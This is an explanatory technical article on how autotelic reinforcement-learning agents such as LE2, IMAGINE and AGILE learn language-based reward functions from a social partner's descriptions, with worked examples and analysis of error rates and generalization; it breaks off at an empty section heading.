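# Learning goal-achievement rewards from a social partner's descriptions in autotelic agents

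## How a description of behaviour becomes a reward

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end or goal) is a computer program that sets its own goals, pursues them and rewards itself for reaching them. Researchers build such agents, often in simulated worlds, to study how a machine could keep acquiring skills somewhat as a child does through play. A child who decides to stack three cups can see whether they are stacked, but a program starts without the ability to judge whether it has reached its goal. One way to acquire that ability is from a social partner, a person or a program standing in for one, who watches the agent and then describes what it has just done.

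### Reinforcement learning with goals

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action, observes the next state and receives a number, the reward. A series of steps makes up an episode, and the record of an episode is a trajectory. Over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy, the part that chooses actions, to collect more reward. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function, and in this framework it represents the agent's goal. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of chess, where the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) points out that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It matters only because it ranks some ways of behaving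 above others.

One reward function trains one skill, but a person can learn many, such as playing chess, cooking and drawing. To train a single agent for many goals, researchers give its policy the current goal as a second input. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) defines a goal as an embedding paired with a goal-achievement function. The embedding is a list of numbers that represents the goal and goes into the policy. The goal-achievement function checks the state of the world against the goal and produces the reward.

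Engineers normally write each goal and its goal-achievement function in advance, and also choose which goal the agent pursues. An agent is autotelic when it chooses its goals itself. Under the survey's broad definition, this includes agents that only choose among predefined goals and goal-achievement functions. The problem is harder when an agent comes up with new goals, because nobody has written goal-achievement functions for them and the agent has to learn those too.

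### Where hand-written rewards run out

Writing a reward function can be laborious even for one task. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite a brick-stacking project that used a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, all needing careful weights. They add that writing rewards by hand fails when the engineer does not know what acceptable behaviour would look like. Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019) observe in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* that the work must also be repeated for every new task.

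This problem is easy to overstate. If goals are positions, one line of code covers all of them by checking whether the object is within a small distance of the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues used that rule for their simulated robot arm, and an agent could invent new target positions indefinitely without anyone writing a second rule.

A goal stated in language, such as "grow any blue object", has no obvious distance from a scene. The scene either meets the condition or doesn't, and every new verb or category needs its own test. An agent that composes its own goals may produce one that its engineers never thought of and so wrote no test for.

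### Descriptions, instructions and other kinds of teaching

A description is a sentence saying what the agent did, given afterwards. An instruction comes beforehand. "Grasp the red lamp" and "you grasped the red lamp" share most of their words, but they ask different things of the speaker. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) treats an instruction as a partial policy, meaning that it picks out the action to take in some set of states. (The same paper uses "description" for a statement about value, such as blue being worth −2. A social partner's descriptions are about events.)

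Two common alternatives to describing what the agent did are demonstrating the task and scoring the agent's attempts with a number. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) compares the three. A demonstrator has to understand how the agent moves and what its actions do, and may need special equipment such as motion capture. A score takes less expertise to give but carries little information. Most people can give a description, because they only have to look at, for example, the path a robot took through a house and say where it went.

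Describing has a further advantage when nobody knows in advance what the world allows, because a describer can name an outcome after it happens. An instructor has to name it beforehand, and one who does not know which objects the agent can lift, or which can grow, will leave out possible goals and may set impossible ones. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, and add that real parents and children rarely follow a routine of command and then reward.

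However, if the agent waits for descriptions and never touches a lamp, nobody will describe it grasping one. Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In their setting, the agent receives an instruction, responds, and learns only which instruction would have suited its response. They measure regret, the total shortfall over T rounds between the agent's responses and the best available ones. If the agent has K possible responses and nothing it learns about one carries over to another, then for any learning method there is some environment in which the regret reaches at least √(KT)/8, with a fixed probability above zero. When a response is a robot's whole trajectory, K is extremely large, so teaching by description can only work at that scale if the agent can generalize from behaviours it has tried to those it has not.

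### One episode with a red lamp

The following example uses vocabulary from Playground, the flat simulated world in which Colas and colleagues trained an agent called IMAGINE. The agent is a hand that moves among three objects. It receives each object's type, colour, size and position, and whether the hand is holding that object.

Say an episode ends with the hand holding a red lamp. The social partner here is a scripted one, a hand-written program that reads the simulator's state and returns the true descriptions on its list. The grasp makes five of them true:

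- you grasp red lamp
- you grasp any lamp
- you grasp red furniture
- you grasp any furniture
- you grasp any red thing

A sentence about the hand's position, such as "you go bottom left", may also be true, but it is left out of this example. The agent removes the word "you" from each sentence and keeps the rest as a goal it can pursue later. It also stores five positive examples, each containing the final state, one of the five goals and the label 1.

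Positive examples alone are not enough to train a classifier, since one that always output yes would fit them perfectly. Lair and colleagues note that the partner never reports a failure, so the agent has to infer the failures. It uses closed-world labelling, which counts a known goal (one the partner has described at least once) as not achieved if the partner did not mention it after the episode. Suppose there are twelve known goals, the five above and these seven: grasp blue lamp, grasp red chair, grasp any chair, grasp any blue thing, grasp red cat, grow red cat, grow any animal. The partner mentioned none of the seven, so the agent stores each in memory with the same final state and the label 0. If D is the set of goals described after the episode and G the set of known goals, every goal in D gets a 1 and every goal in G but outside D gets a 0.

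One episode has produced twelve labels, whereas a yes or no on the goal the agent was pursuing would have produced one. But the seven zeros are reliable only if the partner states every true description on its list after each episode. Closed-world labelling assumes such an exhaustive partner. If the partner had left out "you grasp any furniture", a real success would have gone into memory as a failure. Later experiments measure the effect of such omissions.

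The rule also doesn't cover sentences the partner has never used. For example, the agent might compose "grow red lamp" by itself, an impossible goal in Playground, and no stored example would directly apply to it.

The agent then trains a classifier on these examples. The classifier takes a state and a goal sentence and returns 1 or 0. After thousands of episodes, "grasp red lamp" has appeared with the label 1 in states where the agent holds a red lamp, with lamps of many sizes in many places. It has appeared with the label 0 in states where the agent holds a chair or a blue lamp, or where a red lamp is present but not held. Training adjusts the classifier until its output for this sentence depends on whether a red lamp is in the hand. "Furniture" is harder to learn because nothing in the state marks an object as furniture. The classifier has to learn which types of object the word covers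 from the partner's sentences alone.

This trained classifier is the learned reward function. Suppose that in a later episode the agent chooses "grasp red lamp" as its goal and moves its hand. The classifier takes the resulting state and the goal as input and outputs the reward, 1 or 0, so the partner need not be present. The policy still has to learn how to move the hand by trial and error, because the descriptions supplied only a test for success.

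With a scripted partner, someone has still written the reward tests by hand. The partner has to check whether the agent is holding a lamp before it can report the fact, so its program contains the tests that the agent was supposed to do without. Such a simulation can still show that an agent can recover those tests from sentences. Lair and colleagues concede that their partner has this built-in knowledge, and suggest that a person could in theory replace it.

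### Measuring the errors

A learned reward function can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reward of 1 for a goal the agent did not achieve, for example when the hand rests against the red lamp without gripping it. A false negative is a reward of 0 for a goal the agent did achieve, perhaps because the lamp is an unusually dark red.

Take 100 final states and run the classifier on each with the goal "grasp red lamp". Suppose the hand really holds a red lamp in 10 of them, and the results are these:

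| | Classifier returns 1 | Classifier returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lamp in the hand | 8 | 2 (false negatives) |
| No red lamp in the hand | 4 (false positives) | 86 |

Precision is the share of positive classifications that are correct, here 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real successes that the classifier detects, here 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.73.

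Simple accuracy would be much higher, at 94%, but a classifier that always returned 0 would reach 90% without ever giving a reward. Real training data can be more lopsided than this. In the experiments of Lair and colleagues, up to 95% of the examples for some goals were negative.

The two errors also affect learning differently. False positives reward the wrong behaviour. If the agent gets the same reward for touching the lamp as for gripping it, the reward doesn't train it to grip. False negatives withhold reward when the agent has achieved the goal, which slows learning and can stop it altogether if recall for that goal is close to zero. F1 doesn't capture this difference, since swapping the values of precision and recall leaves it unchanged.

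The meaning of a reported F1 also depends on whether the researchers averaged over goals and where the correct answers come from. Lair and colleagues found that their overall precision and recall looked nearly perfect from the start of training, while the averages of the scores for each goal took around 80,000 episodes to reach that level. They checked their classifier against the simulator's own record. IMAGINE also computes an F1 during training, to decide when to stop updating the classifier, but it uses examples held out from the agent's own recent episodes. Mistakes in the partner's descriptions would therefore affect that score without being detected.

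### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling means reusing a past trajectory as practice for a goal other than the one the agent was pursuing. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce it with a hockey player whose shot misses to the right but would have scored had the net stood further over. Relabelling works because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them. In a test where the agent had to flip a row of bits into a target pattern, a standard algorithm managed rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) notes that the method usually assumes that a reward function is available to score the substitute goal and that each state achieves exactly one goal. Grasping the red lamp breaks the second assumption because it achieves five goals at once. An agent taught by descriptions needs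 neither assumption, because it learns its own reward function, which can recognise several goals in the same state. If the agent set out to grasp a red cat and grasped the lamp instead, this classifier can identify "grasp any lamp" as a goal the trajectory did achieve, and the policy trains on that. If the classifier wrongly marks a goal as achieved, the policy trains on behaviour that doesn't achieve it.

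### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on how well this works. Some studies train the whole agent in simulation with a scripted partner and count how many goals it masters. Offline classifier tests score the reward function alone on trajectories collected beforehand. Other trials replace the script with a trained model or a person, whose descriptions may be incomplete or wrong. There are also conceptual proposals. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021), for example, draws on studies of children's learning to describe what an agent would need before ordinary people could teach it.

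## Simulations with a scripted partner: LE2 and IMAGINE

Lair and colleagues built LE2 (Language Enhanced Exploration) in 2019, and much the same team followed it with IMAGINE in 2020. Both agents train in simulation with a scripted partner and learn their reward functions by closed-world labelling. Lair and colleagues also trained an agent on the simulator's true reward, which let them measure directly what an agent loses by having to learn the reward itself. Colas and colleagues designed IMAGINE's reward function to evaluate a scene one object at a time so that the agent could interpret sentences the partner had never used.

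### LE2: an arm, two sticks and 51 sentences

The LE2 agent controls a simulated 2D robot arm with three joints and a gripper. At each step it sets the speed of each joint and opens or closes the gripper. It receives 17 numbers: the three joint angles and the positions of the gripper, two stick handles, two stick ends and two objects. One object is a magnet, and the partner calls the other "the scratch", which is French for Velcro. The arm has to use the matching stick to pick up each object.

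The partner's list has 51 sentences. Forty-five describe the hand, a stick or an object moving right, left, higher or lower, or ending up in the centre or one of the four corners. Four describe the arm grasping a stick or an object, and two describe it bringing a stick closer to the object it fits. An untrained arm will soon move its hand to the right by accident, but to grasp the magnet it must pick up the magnetic stick by its handle and guide the far end to the magnet. The agent starts with no goals and gains one each time the partner uses a new sentence, so the easy goals come first and practising them leads to the harder ones.

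LE2 represents each sentence as the average of the GloVe vectors of its words. GloVe is a published collection of word vectors learned from large amounts of text. An average ignores word order, so "the stick is above the magnet" and "the magnet is above the stick" would get the same vector. This causes no problem here because no two of the 51 sentences contain the same words in a different order.

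The reward function is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the goal has been achieved. Its inputs are the current state, the change in state since the start of the episode, and the goal vector. It needs the change to tell whether the hand has shifted to the right. Most labels are negative, and a newly discovered goal has few examples of any kind. Lair and colleagues therefore balance the training data by drawing a similar number of examples for each goal where they can and making at least 20% of the examples positive. They single out new goals as a risk, because an agent that can't recognise success at a goal may get stuck on it.

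LE2 also chooses goals that help it collect more of the rare descriptions. The value of a goal is the sum of pᵢ/nᵢ over all descriptions, where nᵢ is the number of times the partner has given description i, and pᵢ is the probability, estimated from recent episodes, that the agent will receive it when pursuing that goal. Grabbing an object has a higher value than moving the gripper to the right, because the agent might go on to lift the object, while moving right seldom leads to anything rare. The agent usually chooses goals with probability proportional to their value, and occasionally picks one at random regardless of value.

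Every 600 episodes, Lair and colleagues tested their agents on all 51 goals, including any not yet discovered. The agent that trained on the true reward peaked at 98%. The agent with the learned reward mastered the easier half of the goals just as quickly, then slowed down, but eventually mastered almost all 51. Lair and colleagues attribute the delay to the reward function's poor predictions early on. In their plot of one goal in one run, moving the magnet to the bottom right, the policy improves just after the reward function does, which fits this explanation.

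Learning the reward function thus slowed LE2's learning but reduced its final skill only slightly. The reward function's task was easy in one respect, though, because it was trained on descriptions of the same goals it later had to judge. A classifier that treated the 51 sentences as unrelated labels might have done as well. Lair and colleagues suggest training the language encoding together with the rest of the agent, so that what the agent learns about one object could carry over to another.

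### The world and the language of IMAGINE

IMAGINE (Intrinsic Motivations And Goal INvention for Exploration) follows that suggestion. Its agent trains in Playground, the setting of the red lamp example, a square 2.4 units wide. The agent is a small disc that can move up to 0.15 units in each direction per step. It picks up an object by touching it and closing its gripper, and can hold only one at a time. Each scene contains three objects from 32 types: ten each of animals, plants and furniture, and the two supplies, water and food. Every object is red, green or blue, and its exact shade, size and starting position vary. Animals grow when the agent brings them water or food, plants grow only with water, and furniture never grows.

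A small grammar generates the partner's sentences. "Go" takes one of nine zones, such as "bottom left". "Grasp" takes a colour, or "any", followed by a type or category of object, as in "grasp red cat" and "grasp any furniture". "Grow" works the same way but only with living things, and both verbs also allow forms like "grasp any blue thing". The grammar yields 256 achievable goals, including about 150 for grasping and about 95 for growing. Colas and colleagues withheld 64 of them from the partner, including every "grow" sentence that names a plant, to test the agent on them later. The partner uses the other 192.

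### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent chooses a goal. With imagination switched off, it picks at random from its known goals. With imagination on, half of its choices are imagined goals. Before the partner's first description it has no goals at all, and the policy receives random numbers instead.
2. The partner hears the goal and arranges the scene. The agent acts until the episode ends and stores every step it took.
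3. The partner reads the final state and returns every true sentence on its list.
4. The agent adds any new sentences to its known goals and stores positive and negative examples by closed-world labelling.
5. Every 1,200 episodes, the agent trains its language encoder and reward function together on these examples. Each batch of 512 covers all the known goals, with 20% positives for each.
6. Every two episodes, the agent updates its policy. It draws stored steps from memory, relabels them with substitute goals, computes the rewards with its reward function and trains on the result.

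The language encoder in step 5 is a recurrent neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and outputs 100 numbers. Unlike GloVe, it starts with no knowledge of language, so at first "red" is no more related to "blue" than to "grow". It learns what words mean only by adjusting its output until the reward function's predictions match the labels. Colas and colleagues chose not to use a pre-trained language model because they wanted to model an agent that, like an infant, starts without language.

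In step 6, a randomly drawn goal would rarely match the stored state, so the policy would train mostly on rewards of zero. The agent therefore runs 40 candidate goals through the reward function and, half the time, picks one that the function classifies as achieved. This makes learning more efficient, but it also adds false positives to the training data. Suppose two of the 40 candidates match a state, and the function accepts both but also wrongly accepts 2% of the other 38. It then accepts about 2.8 candidates on average, and roughly a quarter of those are wrong.

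The classifier also has to classify kinds of states that are missing from its training data. The partner describes only the final state of each episode, but the policy needs rewards for intermediate steps too.

### How the reward function judges a scene

With slightly simplified symbols, the reward function for a scene of three objects is:

R(s, g) = OR[ f(s₁ ⊙ α), f(s₂ ⊙ α), f(s₃ ⊙ α) ]

Here s is the state and g is the encoded goal.

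The agent first divides the state by object. The part for object 1, s₁, contains the agent's position, the state of its gripper, the object's type, colour, size and position, and whether the agent is holding the object. It also contains the change in each of these since the episode began. The agent needs these changes to recognise growth, because a cat that is large now may already have been large at the start.

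A single-layer network computes the attention vector α from g, so α depends on the goal. It has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry in s₁. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so an attention value near 0 erases an entry and a value near 1 keeps it. Colas and colleagues found that, after training, the vector for "grow" goals picked out the change in size, and the vector for "go" goals picked out the agent's position. The method for object types was less obvious. An object's type takes up 32 entries, a single 1 and 31 zeros. When the goal mentions a dog, the vector erases the dog entry and keeps the rest. A dog then leaves only zeros, while any other object leaves a 1, which shows that it's the wrong type.

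The small neural network f turns each filtered list into a score between 0 and 1, and OR returns 1 if at least one score is above 0.5. Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, a companion paper by the same group, put the principle simply: if any object satisfies the goal, the whole scene does. (The OR is itself a small neural network, trained in advance to imitate the logical operation, because the training method has to pass corrections back through every part of the formula.)

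Suppose the goal is "grow red cat", and the agent has just fed a blue cat while a red cat stood nearby. The scene contains something red, a cat, and something that has grown, so a classifier that processed the whole scene at once could easily misclassify it as a success. The network f scores each cat separately, and should give the blue cat a low score because of its colour and the red cat a low score because its size hasn't changed. Since the same f scores every object, what it learns about a cat in the first position also applies to a cat in the third.

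This structure also limits which goals the agent can represent. The network f receives one object at a time, so it can't evaluate a goal like "grasp the thing to the right of the dog". Karch and colleagues extended it to score pairs of objects, so a scene of four objects requires six scores. On goals the partner had described, the extended function reached an F1 of 0.92 for sentences about two objects and 0.98 for sentences about one. Neither version can represent a goal such as "grow every plant", because a single grown plant would satisfy the OR.

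Because the function treats all objects alike, it can also process scenes with more than three. Karch and colleagues reason that the OR works equally well for any number of objects, which is true if the individual scores are correct. But if f wrongly accepted 1% of objects, independently of one another, a scene of three would produce a false positive about 3% of the time and a scene of ten almost 10% of the time. They tested only the policy in larger scenes. After training with three objects, it still performed reasonably on described goals in scenes with up to ten.

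### Results on described goals

On the goals that the partner describes, IMAGINE reached an average success rate of 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across ten training runs. Colas and colleagues tested each goal in 30 newly generated scenes, so the agent can't have memorised the solutions. (Its performance on the 64 withheld goals was lower.)

Much of this success depends on judging objects one by one. In a separate test on 50,000 recorded trajectories, the reward function reached an F1 of 0.98 on described goals, against 0.60 for a version that processed the whole scene at once, which was too inaccurate to train a policy with. When Colas and colleagues kept the object-by-object reward function but gave the policy a whole-scene design, the success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.40. So IMAGINE learned what the words meant from the descriptions, but its designers had built in the assumption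 that the world consists of separate objects with the same set of properties.

The recorded trajectories came from an agent that had already learned to act. Karch and colleagues first tried 50,000 trajectories of random actions, but the reward function learned poorly from them because some goals had too few positive examples. This is a circular problem for an agent that starts from nothing, because it needs a good reward function to become skilled and needs skill to get the descriptions that train the reward function. LE2 avoids this problem by starting with goals it can reach by accident. IMAGINE does the same, and its partner also arranges the scenes.

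Colas and colleagues did not train a version of IMAGINE on the true reward, so of the two systems, only LE2 shows how much worse an agent does when it has to learn the reward.

### What the partner does besides describing

When IMAGINE announces a goal, the partner makes sure the scene contains what the goal requires. For "grasp red cat", it adds a red cat. For a "grow" goal, it also adds water or food if the goal names an animal, and water if it names a plant. It fills the remaining places with random objects, which give the agent a chance to discover something else.

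This helps the agent a great deal. If the simulator drew all three objects independently, with every type and colour equally likely, a red cat would appear in about 3% of scenes, and a red cat with something to feed it in about 0.4%. An agent trying to grow red cats would be unable to do so in nearly every scene. The partner also gives the agent a hint when it supplies water for a plant. It never describes a plant growing by name, but it does bring the only supply that makes one grow.

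Colas and colleagues defend the arrangement as a model of parents, who set up situations just beyond what a child can already do. That is a fair reason to study it, but the agent that reached 0.95 had a partner that both gave descriptions and set up situations, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two kinds of help.

A later version of Playground, the text-only Little-Zoo, gives some idea of what the agent would face without the preparation. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built it in *MAGELLAN* for an agent based on a language model. A goal there is an instruction combined with a starting scene, and nobody adds missing objects. 80% of the goals sampled for training were impossible. For example, "grow lion" is impossible when the scene has no water to grow the plants that the task depends on. Gaven and colleagues were studying how an agent should choose among many goals,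 and they gave it a correct test of success, so their results don't show whether a reward function learned from descriptions would cope with such scenes.

The descriptions are also better than any person's would be. By default, IMAGINE's partner is always present, accurate and exhaustive. Colas and colleagues tested a partner who was sometimes absent and one who left things out, but not one who said false things. A reviewer of their paper asked why not, and they list unreliable feedback as future work.

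Another reviewer asked when a person would be available to label what the agent had achieved, but not to say whether it had reached the goal it had set itself. This is a good question, especially since this partner hears the goal before every episode and could easily answer yes or no at the end. One reply is that a full description yields more labels, as with the red lamp. But much of that advantage would disappear if the person mentioned only one or two things.

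Sigaud and colleagues observe that the partner, by describing some interactions and ignoring others, also guides which goals the agent learns to represent. In Playground, the agent can carry food to a sofa, but the partner has no sentence for this. The agent might still imagine the goal "grow red sofa" and try it, but the partner will never comment on the attempt.

Finally, the simulator supplies each object's properties, so IMAGINE doesn't have to recognise anything by sight. To judge whether it has achieved "grasp red lamp", the agent only needs to learn which entries to check. Colas and colleagues left out vision so they could study imagined goals separately from perception, and Karch and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to encode the objects' features. The conference's summary of the reviews for Colas and colleagues describes the environment as "quite simplistic" and calls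 for a richer grammar, but praises the thorough experiments.

### AGILE: learning the reward from a prepared dataset

An agent can also learn a language-based reward without a partner who comments on its behaviour. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, did this with AGILE, a system for training agents to follow instructions. They prepared a dataset in advance that paired each instruction with examples of states that satisfy it, and these pairs served as positive examples. The negative examples were states that the agent itself had visited, each paired with the instruction it was following at the time. (Some of those states were really successes, and the method needed a correction for this.)

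The classifier D takes an instruction c and a state s, and outputs the probability that the state satisfies the instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever D(c, s) is above 0.5. Training pushes the output towards 1 on the dataset's examples by lowering −log D(c, s), and towards 0 on the agent's own states by lowering −log(1 − D(c, s)). As the agent gets better at producing states that score above 0.5, the classifier has to rely on subtler differences between those states and the dataset's examples.

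Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a five-by-five grid containing coloured blocks. The agent saw the grid as an image of 56 by 56 pixels, so unlike LE2 and IMAGINE, it had to learn to recognise the objects. One set of 990 instructions concerned spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent trained on the true reward, and also trained to predict that reward, reached 99.9%.

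Without the additional task, the true-reward agent learned more slowly than AGILE, the opposite of what happened with LE2. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that AGILE's classifier helped because its early false positives rewarded the agent for partial progress, and it became stricter as it improved. The difference in data probably matters too, because AGILE has examples of success for its instructions from the start, while LE2 has none for a goal until the arm happens to achieve it.

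AGILE needed many of those examples. It reached a success rate of about 60% with 8,000 and needed more than 100,000 for its best results. In a second task, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no test for success in this task, but they did write a program that generated 100,000 correct arrangements. They point out that people could label images instead. When they inspected 200 of the agent's attempts by eye, 58% were correct. The agent succeeded in 92% of attempts with four blocks, but only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

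AGILE also provides direct evidence that a learned reward function can remain useful when the policy it was trained with starts to fail. Bahdanau and colleagues made the red squares impossible to move, and success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward function and continued training the policy on its output, which raised success to 69.3%. The reward function still worked because it had learned what the instructions required, which the change in physics did not affect. An autotelic agent relies on the same separation between reward and policy whenever it uses its reward function to practise without the partner.

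AGILE is not autotelic, because its instructions come from outside the agent. Its data collection method would also be hard to use with an agent that invents its own goals, since someone has to think of every goal and produce examples of it before training begins. In LE2 and IMAGINE, the partner can wait to see what the agent does and then describe it.

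## Tests of the learned reward on goals the partner never described

IMAGINE composes new goals by swapping words. If the partner has said both "you grasp red lion" and "you grow red lion", the agent treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so from "grasp green tree" it can compose "grow green tree". It has no labelled example of success or failure at this goal, because the partner never uses that sentence and closed-world labelling covers only known goals. Any reward the agent receives while practising the goal comes from its own reward function, which has to generalise from other sentences that share words with this one.

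Practice on an imagined goal therefore helps only if the reward function already rewards the right outcome and the policy doesn't yet achieve it reliably. If the reward function treated "grow green tree" as "grasp green tree", the agent would practise picking up trees. It wouldn't discover the mistake through more practice, because its attempts produce no new labels for that sentence.

There is some reason to expect the reward function to generalise to new goals before the policy does. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that knowing what an instruction requires should transfer to new cases better than knowing how to carry it out. For example, an agent can recognise that a tree has grown just by noticing that it is larger, but to make the tree grow it has to know that trees need water.

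### The 64 withheld goals

The goals that Colas and colleagues withheld from the partner test five types of generalization:

| What is new | Example | Related sentences the partner uses | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | grasp red tree | grasp green tree, grasp red cat | 4 |
| An object word | grasp red flower | grasp red cat, but never "flower" | 8 |
| A verb with a category | grasp any animal | grow any animal, grasp any furniture | 4 |
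| A verb with an object | grasp any fly | grow any fly, grasp any cactus | 4 |
| A verb with objects that respond differently to it | grow any cactus | grow any cat, grasp any cactus | 44 |

To interpret "grasp red tree", the agent has to combine what it learned about "red" from other objects with what it learned about "tree" from trees of other colours. For "grasp any animal", it also has to know which objects are animals, and it can only have learned that from sentences about growing. "Grow any cactus" combines familiar words too, but achieving it takes a partly new action, because food doesn't make plants grow.

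The 44 plant goals make up more than two thirds of the test, so an average over all the withheld goals mostly reflects performance on them.

The agent fails on goals containing "flower" because the word appears in none of the sentences it learns from. The agent does encounter flowers, and the partner may describe it as holding a plant or a red thing. But training adjusts values only for words the language encoder reads, so "flower" keeps its random starting values. Karch and colleagues explain that the unfamiliar word disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence, so the agent can't just ignore it and follow "grasp red". For "grasp any flower", the agent would have to infer by elimination that the one object it has no name for is the flower. Imagining goals doesn't help, because the agent composes them only from words it has heard.

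Colas and colleagues describe the withheld sentences as new combinations of familiar words, but these eight are not. Systematic generalization is the ability to interpret such combinations correctly, so failure on "flower" is not evidence against it.

### Scores on recorded trajectories

In the test on 50,000 recorded trajectories, Colas and colleagues also scored the reward function on the withheld goals. They trained the classifier on the final states of some episodes and tested it on states from any point in other episodes. The table gives the average F1, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

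| Reward network | Described goals | Withheld goals |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one object at a time | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
| Processes the whole scene at once | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

A score of 0.64 is mediocre. If precision and recall were both 0.64, more than a third of the rewards for new goals would be wrong. "Flower" explains only part of the drop, because even if all eight flower goals scored zero, the other 56 would average only 0.73. The standard deviation is also large, so networks with the same design generalized well in some training runs and poorly in others.

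Karch and colleagues also relabelled the same trajectories using only "grasp" sentences and tested the extended reward function that scores pairs of objects. Its F1 was 0.94 on 11 withheld goals such as "grasp red tree", "grasp any animal" and "grasp any fly". That network, at least, handles new combinations with "grasp" well, so most of the errors behind the 0.64 probably involve growing plants or the word "flower".

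All of these scores come from trajectories produced by an already trained agent. In IMAGINE's normal training, the reward function and the policy learn together, so the reward function sees different states. Colas and colleagues also checked the reward function at intervals during this joint training and report good generalization on four of the five types after 25,000 episodes. Karch and colleagues describe the same kind of check, but they thought the reward function generalized worse than the policy, especially on new colour-object pairs and on grasping flies. The states for these checks also came from a separately trained policy, however, and both groups warn that the scores may not reflect how the reward function generalizes during joint training.

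F1 is hard to interpret because it depends on how common success is in the test data. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. Its F1 is 0.85 if 10% of the test states are successes, but 0.57 if only 1% are.

The policy being trained also affects which errors matter. It learns to reach states that earn a reward, including any that the reward function wrongly accepts. A fixed set of states from a different policy may contain few of these, which would make F1 misleadingly high. F1 can also be misleadingly low if most of the reward function's errors are on states that the agent being trained never reaches.

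However, *RoboReward* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, found that reward models that were more accurate offline led to better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. It also found that even small reward errors could noticeably affect how much a policy improved.

### What practice on imagined goals adds

Policy success gives more direct evidence about joint training, because a policy can't improve much on imagined goals if their rewards are mostly wrong. These are the average success rates on the withheld goals:

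| Policy network | Without imagination | With imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one object at a time | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| Processes the whole scene at once | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |

Both policies learned from the object-by-object reward function, so a reward that generalizes is not enough if the policy can't use it. But the whole-scene policy was weak even on described goals, and might have learned poorly from a perfect reward too.

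Most of the gain from 0.51 to 0.76 must come from plants. Without imagination, the policy did very well on the 12 goals that test new colour-object, verb-category and verb-object pairs, and it failed on the flower goals. If it achieved all 12, none of the eight flower goals, and succeeded in half of its attempts to grow plants, its average would be 0.53, very close to the observed 0.51. Learning to grow plants every time would then raise the average to 0.88.

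The policy's success on goals like "grasp red tree" is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems. If the partner arranges the test scenes as it does in training, with a red tree and two random objects, only about 6% of them contain a second tree, so a policy that ignored "red" would still nearly always succeed. However, a reward function that ignored "red" would wrongly reward the agent whenever it grasped a green tree. This may be one reason the policy appeared to generalize better on colours than the reward function did.

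Practice on some imagined goals also improved performance on others. In one variant, Colas and colleagues removed a random half of the sentences that the agent would have imagined. The agent's performance on plant goals did not differ significantly between those it had imagined and those it hadn't, and it did better on both than an agent without imagination. Imagination brought a significant improvement whether it began after 6,000 episodes or after 48,000.

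### How the agent learns to water plants

The partner's descriptions teach the agent to grow animals, which it can do with either food or water. Food never makes a plant grow, but when Colas and colleagues tested the agent on plants before it had begun to imagine goals, it brought them food and water equally often. That is a sensible guess for an agent that knows only about animals.

The reward function can score plant goals correctly without encoding that plants need water, because it scores "grow" goals by the change in an object's size. If a plant receives food, it stays the same size and the reward is 0, but if it receives water, it grows and the reward is 1. Once the agent began choosing plant goals for itself, it gradually shifted towards using water, correcting its mistaken guess without anyone commenting on its attempts to reach those goals. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural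 adaptation.

This is the clearest case of IMAGINE's reward function training the policy to do something the partner hadn't described. But two details of the set-up make it less surprising.

The word "thing" could give the reward function indirect evidence about plant growth. "Grow any red thing" is not on the withheld list, and an exhaustive partner would say it when a red plant has grown. The reward function would then have examples of grown plants labelled as successes at a "grow" goal. It would still have to combine "grow" with "cactus", a word it knows from sentences about grasping, but it would not have to extend growth from animals to plants without any examples.

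The other is the water that the partner supplies for every plant goal. This leaves one place for a random object, which will be food only about 3% of the time. The test that found an even split between food and water must have used scenes containing both, but in most of the scenes where the agent practised growing plants, water was the only supply. The policy may therefore favour water because it practised mostly with water, rather than because the reward function gave it zeros for bringing food. Relabelled episodes in which the agent happened to carry food to a plant could have provided those zeros, so how much each explanation contributes depends on how often that happened.

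Under either explanation, the reward function has to return 1 when a plant grows. The offline scores suggest it does so imperfectly. If the flower goals scored zero and the 12 goals with new pairs scored about 0.94, the plant goals must have averaged about 0.67. The policy evidently improved despite the errors. Training the agent on the same imagined goals with the simulator's true reward would show how much those errors reduced its performance.

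### How much the built-in object structure contributes

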